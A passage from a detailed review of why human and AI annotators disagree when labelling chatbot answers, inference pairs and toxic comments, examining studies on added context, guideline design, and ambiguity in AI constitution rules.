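Models that predict a spread of scores for each answer did better. One that predicts a mean and a variance reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and picked the preferred answer as well as standard models did. Another, which predicts how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These results are modest, and a wide spread doesn't show what caused it.

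Chatbots that developers use as judges also fail to reflect disagreement. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often when annotators were divided (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). The researchers then looked at the 50 prompts from another benchmark, WildBench, that their own model rated most divisive. In six cases where the prompt was underspecified, one chatbot had asked the user for clarification, and the judge marked that response down in five. Six cases are weak evidence, but a developer who relied on such a judge would be training chatbots not to ask for missing context.

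### Errors and multiple valid readings

Research on inference labelling has gone further in separating mistakes from legitimate differences. In this task, annotators decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 people to judge each of about 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If people make random errors around one right answer, their ratings should form a single bell curve. The researchers fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to some of the ratings for each pair, then checked which better predicted the rest. The two did equally well for most pairs. The mixture did better for nearly all the others, so the ratings for those pairs clustered around more than one value.

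Such clusters could come from different readings of a sentence or from different standards for what "follows". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions minimal, which allowed both.

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, looked in the sentences themselves for reasons that annotators disagreed. Most of their roughly 500 items had labels from 100 people each. In one example, a speaker says that a venue is "not large enough" but that about forty thousand people squeezed in. Three of the original five annotators said it follows that the venue "doesn't hold many people", and two said that this contradicts the speaker. The answer depends on how many people count as "many".

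The researchers found ten reasons of this kind and could assign several to one item. Of the 508 assignments, 347 concerned the meaning of the sentences. Another 102 concerned gaps in the guidelines, which did not specify, for example, the time at which a statement had to be true. The other 59 concerned annotators' habits, such as overlooking a small added detail.

Going by these figures, better guidelines would address only about a fifth of the causes, but that is probably an underestimate. The most common reason for disagreement, assigned 165 times, was that the second sentence was likely but not certain. In one such item, somebody says "It's absurd" and Sir James nods. Of 100 annotators, 63 said it followed that Sir James thought it absurd, and 35 said that this was left open. The researchers treat this as uncertainty in the text, but a rule to accept only what the text strictly states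 would settle the label. Xu and Jurgens note more generally that a text can be ambiguous under one version of a task and unambiguous under another.

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that clearer instructions can usually fix gaps in guidelines, whereas ambiguity in the text calls for writing out each reading and labelling it separately. They acknowledge that no established method exists for telling these two sources apart.

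Annotators sometimes agree on a visibly ambiguous item. Jiang and de Marneffe assign the same potential cause of disagreement to two items on which annotators nearly all agreed. In one, the second sentence added "said the report" to an otherwise identical claim, and 97 of 100 annotators ignored the addition. In the other, the second sentence added "all year round" to a claim about hiring windsurfing equipment, and only 7 ignored it.

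### Asking annotators to review their labels

Annotators can help separate errors from valid differences by judging their own labels later. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 inference items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they saw everybody's labels and explanations without names and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

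According to the first sentence of one item, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". According to the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had labelled this a contradiction, and another had said that the second sentence followed from the first. Both later rejected their own reasoning. The remaining label was "neutral", because the first sentence gives a low price but no maximum.

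By this test, 37.6% of the items contained at least one error. Removing those errors raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Many items still had two or more labels that the annotators who chose them stood by. Removing explanations that most of the other three annotators rejected, regardless of what their authors thought, raised alpha to 0.69. This increase is less informative, for the same reason as the rise in kappa after NVIDIA's filtering.

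Weber-Genzel and colleagues may also have counted some changes of mind as errors. The annotators read one another's reasons before judging their own, so a rejected label could be a mistake, a valid reading they were persuaded to drop, or a close call they would decide differently on another day.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) used a similar review on Reddit comments. Three annotators described the main toxic implication of each comment by answering questions about whom it concerned, whether it was negative and whether it referred to the past, present or future. They then went over their disagreements, corrected their own errors and marked cases where different answers were all correct. Before the review, they chose identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. With errors corrected and compatible answers counted as agreement, they agreed on at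 least 72% of comments for every question.

Agreement improved for different reasons on different questions. On whether the implication was negative, correcting errors raised agreement from 55% to 77%. On the time the implication referred to, correcting errors raised agreement only from 34% to 38%, and most of the remaining rise to 77% came from compatible answers. For instance, one comment about an earthquake in Turkey suggested both that Muslim Turks had suffered harm and that President Erdoğan had behaved badly. Annotators who agreed about the comment picked different implications because the form asked for only one main implication. Allowing several answers would have removed the apparent conflict.

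In most of the remaining disagreements, annotators read a comment differently but accepted the other readings as valid. However, the review covered only 47 of 499 English comments, and the annotators already agreed that all 47 were toxic. It therefore offers no evidence about disputes over whether a comment is toxic.

### Missing facts in health questions

A larger study, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), analysed physicians' judgements of whether chatbot answers to health questions met set criteria. A separate group process had already tagged some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians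 who agree that the evidence is mixed can also agree on whether an answer conveys that.

The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, which Borgohain and Mariathas take as a sign that most disagreement would remain if the gaps were filled. But the 3% measures how well the tags predict disagreement on individual cases, and filling the gaps could reduce total disagreement by more than that. If it brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, disagreement across all 8,526 tagged cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, or by almost a third.

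That estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement, which may not be true. Among seven groups of criteria, physicians disagreed most often about whether an answer had sought enough context (30% of cases). Some may have known what was missing but disagreed about whether the chatbot should have asked for it. A clearer criterion would help settle it, but adding the missing fact about the patient might only make the disagreement irrelevant.

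The study also attributes 81.8% of the variation in physicians' labels to disagreement specific to each case, which overstates how much of the variation is unexplained. The statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case, so the 81.8% includes differences between good and bad answers that every physician recognised. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is also impossible to tell a consistent difference of opinion from a passing one.

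### A taste for short answers, or a guess about the user

When researchers assign a cause to a disagreement afterwards, the cause is a hypothesis about what annotators were thinking, which Jiang and de Marneffe acknowledge is hard to know for certain. Explanations that annotators write while labelling are better evidence. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the VariErr data, values them because they record annotators' reasoning at the time instead of a later rationalisation. The causes in *Diverging Preferences* lack this support because the researchers inferred them from the requests and answers.

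This matters most for verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref request asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. An annotator who chose the short answer might dislike long answers whoever is asking. Another might have pictured someone in a shop with a phone, and would have chosen the long answer for someone planning the purchase at home. Both cast the same vote, and the researchers would classify both under verbosity, which they describe as a matter of individual taste. The same doubt applies to complexity, which *Diverging Preferences* lists under style but describes as disagreement over answers suited to users with different backgrounds and goals.

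The estimated share of disagreement that involves missing context depends heavily on whether disagreements about verbosity count. In MultiPref, an underspecified task played a part in 20% of divided pairs. If verbosity disagreements also reflect guesses about the user, missing context played a part in 38% to 58%, depending on how often the two causes occur together. For HelpSteer2, the same assumption raises the figure from 22% to between 44% and 66%. Sorting more pairs by hand would not narrow these ranges much, but experiments that tell annotators who is asking could.

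## What happens when annotators are given more context

Annotators usually see an item on its own. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of crowd workers in which more than half wanted more context, and over two-thirds thought it would help to know what the labels were for. Several research groups have had people label the same items with and without the missing context.

### How a missing fact splits annotators

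Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* that a moderator would probably call the comment "Keep the hell out" toxic without knowing that the previous comment had asked for the title of a "hell out" film.

As with the coffee question, annotators who see only the comment make assumptions about the missing context. One pictures a regular chasing a newcomer out of a discussion and labels the comment toxic, while another pictures friends joking and labels it harmless. Both might label it harmless if they saw the question about the film.

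Suppose a share q of annotators imagine the hostile situation, and each annotator's label depends only on the situation they imagine. Two annotators picked at random then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 48% if 60% of annotators imagine hostility, 18% if 90% do, and zero if everyone does. But the comment is actually a reply to a question about a film, so the share of wrong labels rises from 60% to 90% to 100% as disagreement falls.

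Added context can change a label even when annotators already agree on it. *Quantifying the impact of context* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) compares the labels that trained annotators gave YouTube comments with and without the surrounding discussion. One comment read "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb". Two annotators who saw only the comment labelled it acceptable. Two others, who knew that the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress, labelled it violent. A researcher who looked for missing context only where annotators disagreed would have missed this comment. Experiments with context therefore need to track whether labels change as well as whether agreement rises.

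### Telling annotators who is asking

Malaviya and colleagues, who came up with the coffee example, ran a direct test on chatbot answers. They took 3,580 requests from five datasets used to evaluate chatbots. Three language models classified each request by whether it needed more context, and all three classified 1,881 as needing it. The models also generated about nine follow-up questions per request, each with a set of possible answers. For coffee, one question was whether the user has hypertension. Choosing one answer to each question produces a description of a particular asker. People who checked a sample rated about 76% of the questions as important and about 90% of the answer sets as realistic.

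The researchers then compared three settings. In the first, neither the chatbots nor the annotators had the context. In the second, only the annotators had it. In the third, both had it. Annotators chose between two chatbots' answers or called a tie. Each of three pairs of chatbots was compared on 100 requests per setting, with three annotators per request, for a total of 2,700 human ratings.

The table shows how often an annotator's choice matched the most common choice for that request.

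| Chatbots compared | No context | Annotators have context | Annotators and chatbots have context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

With more context, human agreement rose by about 3 to 9 percentage points, but only the largest gain, from 66.0% to 74.7%, was statistically significant. Chatbot judges gained 3 to 11 points, all significant. The chatbots judged all 1,881 requests, so smaller differences were detectable.

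These percentages make agreement look higher than it was. Three people choosing at random among the two answers and a tie would score 63% on this measure, or 75% if they never chose a tie. Together, the agreement rates and win rates imply that, across the three pairs, all three annotators made the same choice for 26% of requests without context, 31% when the annotators had it, and 36% when the chatbots had it too. So even with a detailed description of the asker, at least one annotator disagreed with the others on nearly two-thirds of requests.

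The significant gain is also hard to attribute to what the annotators knew, because the chatbots' answers also changed in that setting. Annotators might agree more because one chatbot followed the description better than the other. The second setting, where the answers stayed the same, is a better test, and none of the gains among human annotators there was significant.

The researchers also gave instructions for using the context. Annotators who saw it had to check whether each answer met each of the asker's stated needs before giving an overall preference. The chatbot judges got a new rule to choose the answer that incorporated more of the context. Part of the gain may therefore come from a shared standard.

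Many of the stated needs concerned the answer's length, format or level of detail. Annotators have less reason to disagree about verbosity if they all know that the asker wants a short summary. This gives some support to the view that such disagreements come from different guesses about the asker, but Malaviya and colleagues don't separate the effect of a stated wish for brevity from the effect of a fact about the asker's age or health.

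Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, for requests where one answer met more of the stated needs than the other. The researchers present these as human figures and report gains of 9 to 15 points. However, the no-context figures they subtract to get these gains match the chatbot judges' figures to two decimal places. Either all the figures describe chatbot judges or the gains compare people with chatbots. If the higher figures describe people, the gains over the human baselines are 11 to 13 points. Even then, the baselines include requests where both answers met the same number of needs, and people would probably agree more when one answer met more needs, with or without context.

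Context also changed which chatbot won. Without it, human majorities preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. Gemini still won by 51% to 41% when only the annotators had context, but GPT-4o won by 53% to 33% when the chatbots had it too. The reversal therefore probably reflects GPT-4o's skill at adapting its answers to context more than annotators changing their minds about the same answers. The comparison of Gemma with Jamba followed the same pattern. Chatbot judges, however, reversed their verdicts on both pairs even when the answers were written without context.

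With context, annotators sometimes saw less difference between the options. For Claude and Llama, the share of majority verdicts that were ties rose from 4% to 18% when only the annotators had the context. Annotators with context also justified their choices more often by content and less often by style, length or clarity.

### Comments with and without the conversation

Researchers studying online abuse have tested a simpler kind of context, the real messages that came before a comment. Malaviya and colleagues instead used models to make up the people asking the questions.

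More context changes some labels, but not in a consistent direction. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of annotators. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the thread title. The majority label differed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labeled toxic only with context and four only without it. This is an uncertain estimate of how often context matters, because each group gave only three labels per comment and two groups without context might also have disagreed on a few comments.

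Xenos and colleagues followed this up with 10,000 comments, and here context made comments look milder more often than it made them look more toxic. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic fell for 24% of comments, rose for 10% and stayed the same for 66%. The majority label stayed the same for about 95%. The figures for changed shares are somewhat inflated because about ten people labelled each comment without context and only five labelled it with context. If one person in ten calls a comment toxic, the share is 10%, which a group of five cannot reproduce. The two sets of labels also came from different projects and probably from different annotators.

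The largest shift was on Twitter. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had workers from a single pool label 8,018 tweets with the preceding thread and then, about three months later, without it. Workers labelled 10% of the tweets abusive with the thread and 18% without it.

Swearing explains much of the difference. One person, joking in reply to somebody who had just described an imaginary phone call, tweeted that they were "hanging up now", with an expletive. Read alone, the tweet looks like an angry end to a real call. The correlation between containing a swear word and being labelled abusive was 0.77 when annotators saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they also saw the thread. Without the thread, annotators seem to have relied on the same cue, swearing, so they could agree on a label that they would have changed after reading the thread.

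Menini and colleagues also observe that annotators who saw the thread called fewer tweets abusive when it was longer, 12% with one earlier tweet and 6% with more than five. This evidence is weakened by the fact that tweets from long conversations looked milder even without the thread. Annotators who saw no thread labelled 14% of them abusive, compared with 20% of tweets with one earlier tweet. Seeing the thread did reduce the share proportionately more in long conversations, by 56% compared with 42%.

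None of these three studies shows that context brought annotators closer together. Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement on 123 texts and got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. Xenos and colleagues and Menini and colleagues report high agreement with context but give no comparable figure for annotation without it.

Ljubešić and colleagues designed their experiment to answer that question. Ten master's students, who had already labelled tens of thousands of comments in earlier projects, rated 10,759 YouTube comments as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. In the first round they read whole discussions. Two weeks later they saw the comments one at a time, in random order. Two people labelled each comment in each round, and nobody saw the same comment twice. Because the round without context came second, any benefit from practice would have favoured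 it.

Agreement was nevertheless higher with context. The median alpha across the ten students was 0.617 with the discussion and 0.582 without it, which by alpha's formula is about 8% less disagreement. Eight of the ten agreed more with their colleagues when they had the discussion. Alpha rose more for replies (from 0.548 to 0.600) than for comments that started a discussion (from 0.607 to 0.617). This fits the gap-filling explanation, because a reply usually depends more on what came before it.

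These students had similar backgrounds and a lot of practice, so differing standards may have caused less of their disagreement than they would among crowd workers. Even so, most of the disagreement remained.

Giving annotators more context can raise their agreement and also change many of their labels. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), crowd workers rated the relevance and usefulness of a dialogue system's replies with three different amounts of the earlier conversation. Workers agreed more when they saw more of it, but the labels given with no earlier conversation matched those given with the intermediate amount only 42% of the time, so workers without context were often judging something else.

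### Cues to the author's dialect

Context can also be information about who wrote the text. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied tweets in African American English, which systems trained on existing datasets wrongly flagged more often than other tweets. Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them significantly less likely to label it offensive, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts.

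The dialect cue might have worked in two ways. It might have supplied missing context, because a word that is an insult in one dialect can be an ordinary word in another. Or it might have changed the annotators' standard, by reminding them that they could be judging a Black author unfairly and so making them more lenient whatever the words meant. To separate these effects, a researcher could explain the disputed words without mentioning dialect or race.

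*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that cues about the author can also backfire, sometimes strengthening annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. Annotators already react differently to African American English. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), white annotators rated tweets in that dialect as slightly more racist than tweets that were merely vulgar, and Black annotators did not. If a cue makes some annotators more lenient and others harsher, the average label may hardly change while disagreement grows.

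### Surer, but no closer together

Most labelling forms cannot distinguish an annotator who is unsure from one who is certain and in the minority. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes them by having each annotator mark the lowest and highest ratings they would accept, instead of a single point on a scale. A wide range means that the annotator finds the item ambiguous, while ranges in different places mean that annotators disagree.

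With the scale running from 0 to 1, let annotator i's range go from l_i to u_i. The ambiguity of an item is the average width of the N annotators' ranges:

M_a = (1/N) Σ_i (u_i − l_i)

To measure disagreement, Chen and Zhang first calculate how much of annotator i's range falls inside annotator j's:

Overlap_ij = max(min(u_i, u_j) − max(l_i, l_j), 0) / (u_i − l_i)

Wide ranges overlap easily, so two very unsure people would seem to agree. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the width of j's range, which is roughly the overlap they would expect if j had placed it at random. They then add up the results over the other annotators, take the average and reverse the sign:

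M_d = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} [Overlap_ij − (u_j − l_j)]

A negative score means that annotators agree more than random placement would produce, and a positive score means that they agree less.

Suppose two annotators rate how toxic a curt reply is. Without the previous comment, one accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.4 and the other anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The shared stretch is 0.1 long, which is half of the first range and a quarter of the second. Subtracting the other person's width gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, so the disagreement score is −0.075. Both annotators then read the previous comment and become more certain, but one settles on a low rating and the other on a higher one:

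| | First annotator | Second annotator | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.30 | −0.075 |
| With context | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The added context reduced ambiguity by two-thirds, but disagreement rose. Resolving each person's uncertainty revealed a difference between the annotators.

Chen and Zhang tested two remedies for disagreement on 50 Wikipedia comments, which annotators rated for toxicity, and 50 word pairs, which they rated for similarity. In the context arm, annotators saw the comment before the one they were rating, or a sentence using each word in the pair. In the guidelines arm, they received five or six rules that other workers had written after discussing items they disagreed about. One rule was that criticism of policies rather than people is not toxic. Every arm used new annotators.

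For the 10% of items most ambiguous at the start, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% on word similarity and 25.7% on toxicity. For the 10% with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. Each of these figures is based on only five of 50 items.

Adding context to every item significantly reduced average ambiguity on both tasks, but average disagreement rose by 2.06% on word similarity and 3.54% on toxicity. Neither increase met the researchers' threshold for significance, and percentage changes in this score are hard to interpret because a score of zero means chance overlap rather than perfect agreement. Still, the experiment shows that making individual annotators more certain does not necessarily make them agree more.

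The researchers proposed providing context only for the most ambiguous items and guidelines only for those with the most disagreement. They simulated this using ratings they had already collected. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell on both tasks, but not significantly. At most a fifth of the items received either remedy, so a large change in the averages was unlikely.

### Why context can raise disagreement

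Giving annotators more information may increase irreducible disagreement, though Zhang and colleagues expect it to stay constant while reducible disagreement shrinks. If annotators can't tell what a comment means, they may all give it a cautious middling rating, which hides their different standards. Once the meaning is clear, those who mind sarcasm and those who don't can give different ratings. Chen and Zhang suspect that something like this happened in their toxicity task.

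Context can also contradict an assumption that everyone shared. Annotators in the word-similarity task found "bank" and "money" an easy pair until they saw "bank" in a sentence about a man sitting beside a river, which made the pair more ambiguous. Chen and Zhang consider this desirable because the uncertainty was real and annotators had overlooked it. But the researchers had picked the sentence at random from the word's possible senses. A sentence about a savings account would have been equally genuine context and would probably have left the annotators as sure as before.

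Some annotators read the context and others skip it. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues noticed that workers tended to ignore all of the context when shown more of the conversation. They cut the context down to the previous comment and the title, and made workers say whether the previous comment was more, less or equally toxic. Without such a check, context can split annotators who would otherwise agree. Suppose 90% would call a comment harmless when they see it alone, and 90% would call it toxic after reading the thread. If half of them read the thread, the labels divide evenly, and two annotators disagree 50% of the time instead of 18%.

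In that example, more disagreement means the labels have become less reliable, but in the "bank" example it means they represent the item more accurately. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the agreement score alone, so they also need to check what annotators read and why they chose their labels.

### Disputed items settle down without help

Context is expensive to collect, so it makes sense to try it first on the items that annotators dispute most. But a researcher who measures the gain on those same items will usually overestimate it because of regression to the mean. Some items show a lot of disagreement because they are contentious, and others because of an unlucky draw of annotators. Fresh labels for the second kind will usually show less disagreement even if the task hasn't changed.

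A recent experiment is open to this problem. In *Why They Link*, Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2026) asked five crowd workers why people had included links in their tweets, such as to promote something, join a discussion or offer help. They then took 83 replies whose purpose the workers had found unclear or could not agree on, and showed them again with part of the conversation. This time the original five workers reached a majority on 80% of these replies, and five new workers did so on 78%.

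Some of this improvement could have happened without the conversation. Suppose that every tweet had the same underlying split, with half of all workers favouring one purpose, 30% a second and 20% a third. By chance, five workers would fail to reach a majority on 28% of the tweets. If five new workers labelled those tweets, still without the conversation, they would reach a majority on 72% of them, which is not far below 78%. Real tweets differ in how contentious they are, which would make the improvement without context smaller, but the published figures don't show by how much.

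The result for the original workers is more persuasive. Workers who always answered the same question the same way would have repeated their votes and stayed split, so luck can improve their result only to the extent that they are inconsistent. In one of the two examples that Lan and colleagues print, the original votes were two for offering help, two for sharing information and one for promotion. When shown the conversation, three of the same workers chose joining a discussion, which none of them had chosen before, so they seem to have learned something new from it.

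Researchers could isolate the effect of context by sending the disputed items to two new groups of annotators, showing the context to only one group, and counting only the difference between the groups as the effect. Chen and Zhang's experiment includes a partial control of this kind, because both of their remedies went to new annotators. Regression to the mean should have lowered the ambiguity of the most ambiguous items in both arms, but the drop was significant only in the context arm. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because each task had only five such items. Their finding that context lowered ambiguity across all 50 items is more reliable, because they did not select those items for being ambiguous.

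## Clearer instructions and rater training

Annotators who have the same facts can still disagree because they apply different standards. Suppose a company tells its annotators to prefer the shorter of two answers unless it leaves out something important. A user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the shorter answer doesn't mention testing the cleaner on a hidden patch first. Two annotators who agree about carpets, cleaners and what the user wants could still choose different answers if only one of them considers that step important.

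The two annotators might disagree because the rule is unclear. One might take "something important" to mean a step needed to remove the stain, while the other thinks it includes warnings about damage. One more sentence in the instructions could settle that. Alternatively, both might think that warnings count and agree on which omissions are worse, but apply the rule with different severity, so that one forgives small omissions and the other doesn't. Or one annotator might understand the rule but reject it because they think people deserve a full explanation, in which case explaining the rule again won't stop them from choosing the longer answer.

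*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates ambiguity, where the instructions don't determine the label, from error, where annotators don't follow the instructions. Errors call for retraining, feedback or different annotators. Managers often treat all labels with low agreement as errors, and some have refused to pay large numbers of annotators because of them. Withholding pay doesn't clarify an ambiguous task. Under these definitions, an annotator who understands a rule but rejects it makes an error, though retraining may not help.

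The causes are hard to distinguish using labels alone. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish them using 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. For each annotator, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted which conversations that person would call unsafe, then compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. The researchers treat this as a misunderstanding, because the task was to rate only the chatbot's reply. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the researchers treat as a gap in the policy.

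That classification is plausible, but the fitted rules can't confirm it, because an annotator who misread the task would produce the same labels as one who thinks no reply can redeem a hateful conversation. Having annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes, would help. If two annotators cite different guidelines for the same comment, the guidelines probably overlap or conflict. If they cite the same guideline and still disagree, the more likely cause is its wording or a difference in how strictly they apply it.

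### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much instructions matter. Three randomly assigned groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another judged whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition.

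| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines cut the rate at which two annotators disagreed by roughly three-quarters, from about 26% to 6%. Annotators didn't do this by giving nearly every tweet the same label, since agreement and Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) together imply that the less common label made up about 17% of labels with detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other two groups.

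Annotators given the short definition disagreed about as often as those who gave their own opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Apparently, people told to apply criteria without much detail rely on their own views. Other projects whose guidelines run to a sentence or two may have the same problem.

Röttger and colleagues call instructions "descriptive" if they let annotators use their own judgement and "prescriptive" if they impose one view. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants a filter to enforce its policy needs prescriptive ones. Such policies can be long. In 2021, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's moderation guidelines.

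The choice also determines what a disagreement means. Under prescriptive instructions, it suggests that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and either can be fixed. Under descriptive instructions, it may be a real difference in belief, which the researcher wants to keep, or a mistake, and the label doesn't show which. Röttger and colleagues criticize most datasets for serving neither purpose well because their creators never chose between the two approaches. Preference data often has this problem. When two of InstructGPT's contractors chose different answers, for example, the cause could be a difference in taste or a gap in their instructions.

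### Finding the gaps before annotators do

People who write instructions are badly placed to notice what is missing from them. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (*In Search of Ambiguity*, 2021) therefore asked crowd workers to look for gaps before labelling began. First, workers read a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?", searched the web for pictures that would be hard to classify, and gave each a short name, such as "toy dog". The requester (the person who wants the labels) then decided how to classify some of these pictures. Finally, new workers labelled images using instructions that included those decisions.

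The workers found problems that the researchers hadn't thought of. One submitted a Chihuahua as a "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term also means small breeds. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam, but he was a reality television star known as Dog the Bounty Hunter.

To test the revised instructions, the researchers invented requesters with different aims, some of them counterintuitive. One requester asked whether an image contained a dog but wanted wolves and foxes included, because the labels were for a system that avoids animals. Nine workers labelled each image under each version of the instructions. The table shows, for four of the six tasks, how often their labels matched what the requester wanted.

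| Question | What the requester wanted | No examples | Random examples | Named hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Dogs only | 75.6% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs, wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 91.0% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Animals easily mistaken for dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 91.0% |

In all six tasks, naming the hard cases ("robot dog: no") worked better than showing pictures of them. Workers also generalised from the examples to cases the instructions didn't mention. In the task that included wolves and foxes, only 22% of labels for stuffed toys matched the requester's wishes when workers had no examples, but all of them did once the instructions ruled out robot dogs. A rule may not need to cover every case if annotators can infer its purpose from a few well-chosen examples.

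Agreement was a poor guide to whether workers had understood the requester. When the instructions used random examples, only 4 of 27 labels for wolves, foxes and similar animals matched the requester's wishes, because nearly everyone sensibly said that these animals weren't dogs. Naming the hard cases in the instructions raised this to 20 of 27. If every image had the same split, two workers would have agreed 75% of the time with the random examples and 62% of the time with the hard cases named, so a requester who looked only at agreement would have kept the worse instructions.

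### Vague rules for AI behaviour

Developers now write documents, often called constitutions or model specifications, that set out how a chatbot should behave. Annotators, who may be people or AI models, use these rules to decide which answers are better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that annotators inevitably have a lot of latitude, because principles conflict or don't settle the case, and that annotators may use this latitude arbitrarily.

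He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much room written rules leave for interpretation. They turned 56 principles from the constitution of Anthropic's chatbot Claude into rules and had five AI models judge whether chatbot answers complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, they were not unanimous in more than 85%.

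Some of this disagreement might be inconsistency within each model. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) measured both kinds of disagreement using a different set of principles. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. But one model judging the same pair twice agreed with itself only about 80% of the time. The paper concludes that a substantial portion of the disagreement between models comes from real differences in how they read the principles. That portion seems smaller than "substantial" implies, since two models disagreed 28% of the time and a single model disagreed with itself almost 20% of the time.

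He and his colleagues then tried to rewrite the worst rules. They had one model judge each conversation under 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose, and measured the entropy of the 12 verdicts. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that lowered the entropy without changing the meaning too much. They tested the selected wordings on 5,000 other conversations. Average entropy for a rule about minimising threats to humanity fell from 0.413, about what an 11-to-1 split would give, to 0.033. The other four rules improved similarly.

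The researchers describe the entropy as an approximation of aleatoric uncertainty, but a small edit to the text removed most of the entropy. As with the ambiguous questions that Hou and colleagues studied, a developer can reduce this "aleatoric" uncertainty in an afternoon.

The new rules may not mean the same as the old ones. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revised rule only forbids answers that promote or condone them. An answer about train times does neither, so a judge has to decide whether it breaks the original rule, but it plainly doesn't break the revised one. Because the test conversations were ordinary chatbot conversations, this change probably explains much of the drop in entropy for that rule. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen wordings saw no substantial shift in meaning, but the revised rule does require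 less of the chatbot. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule expresses what its author intended.

Like Chen and Zhang, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, separate individual uncertainty from differences between people, but they apply the distinction to rules. Raters say whether a rule permits a particular case. Let x be 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for a rater who can't say either way, as might happen when a school bans AI for homework and a student uses it to quiz herself. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the ambiguity of the rule for that case is

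4x̄(1 − x̄) = 4 × average of x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x between raters

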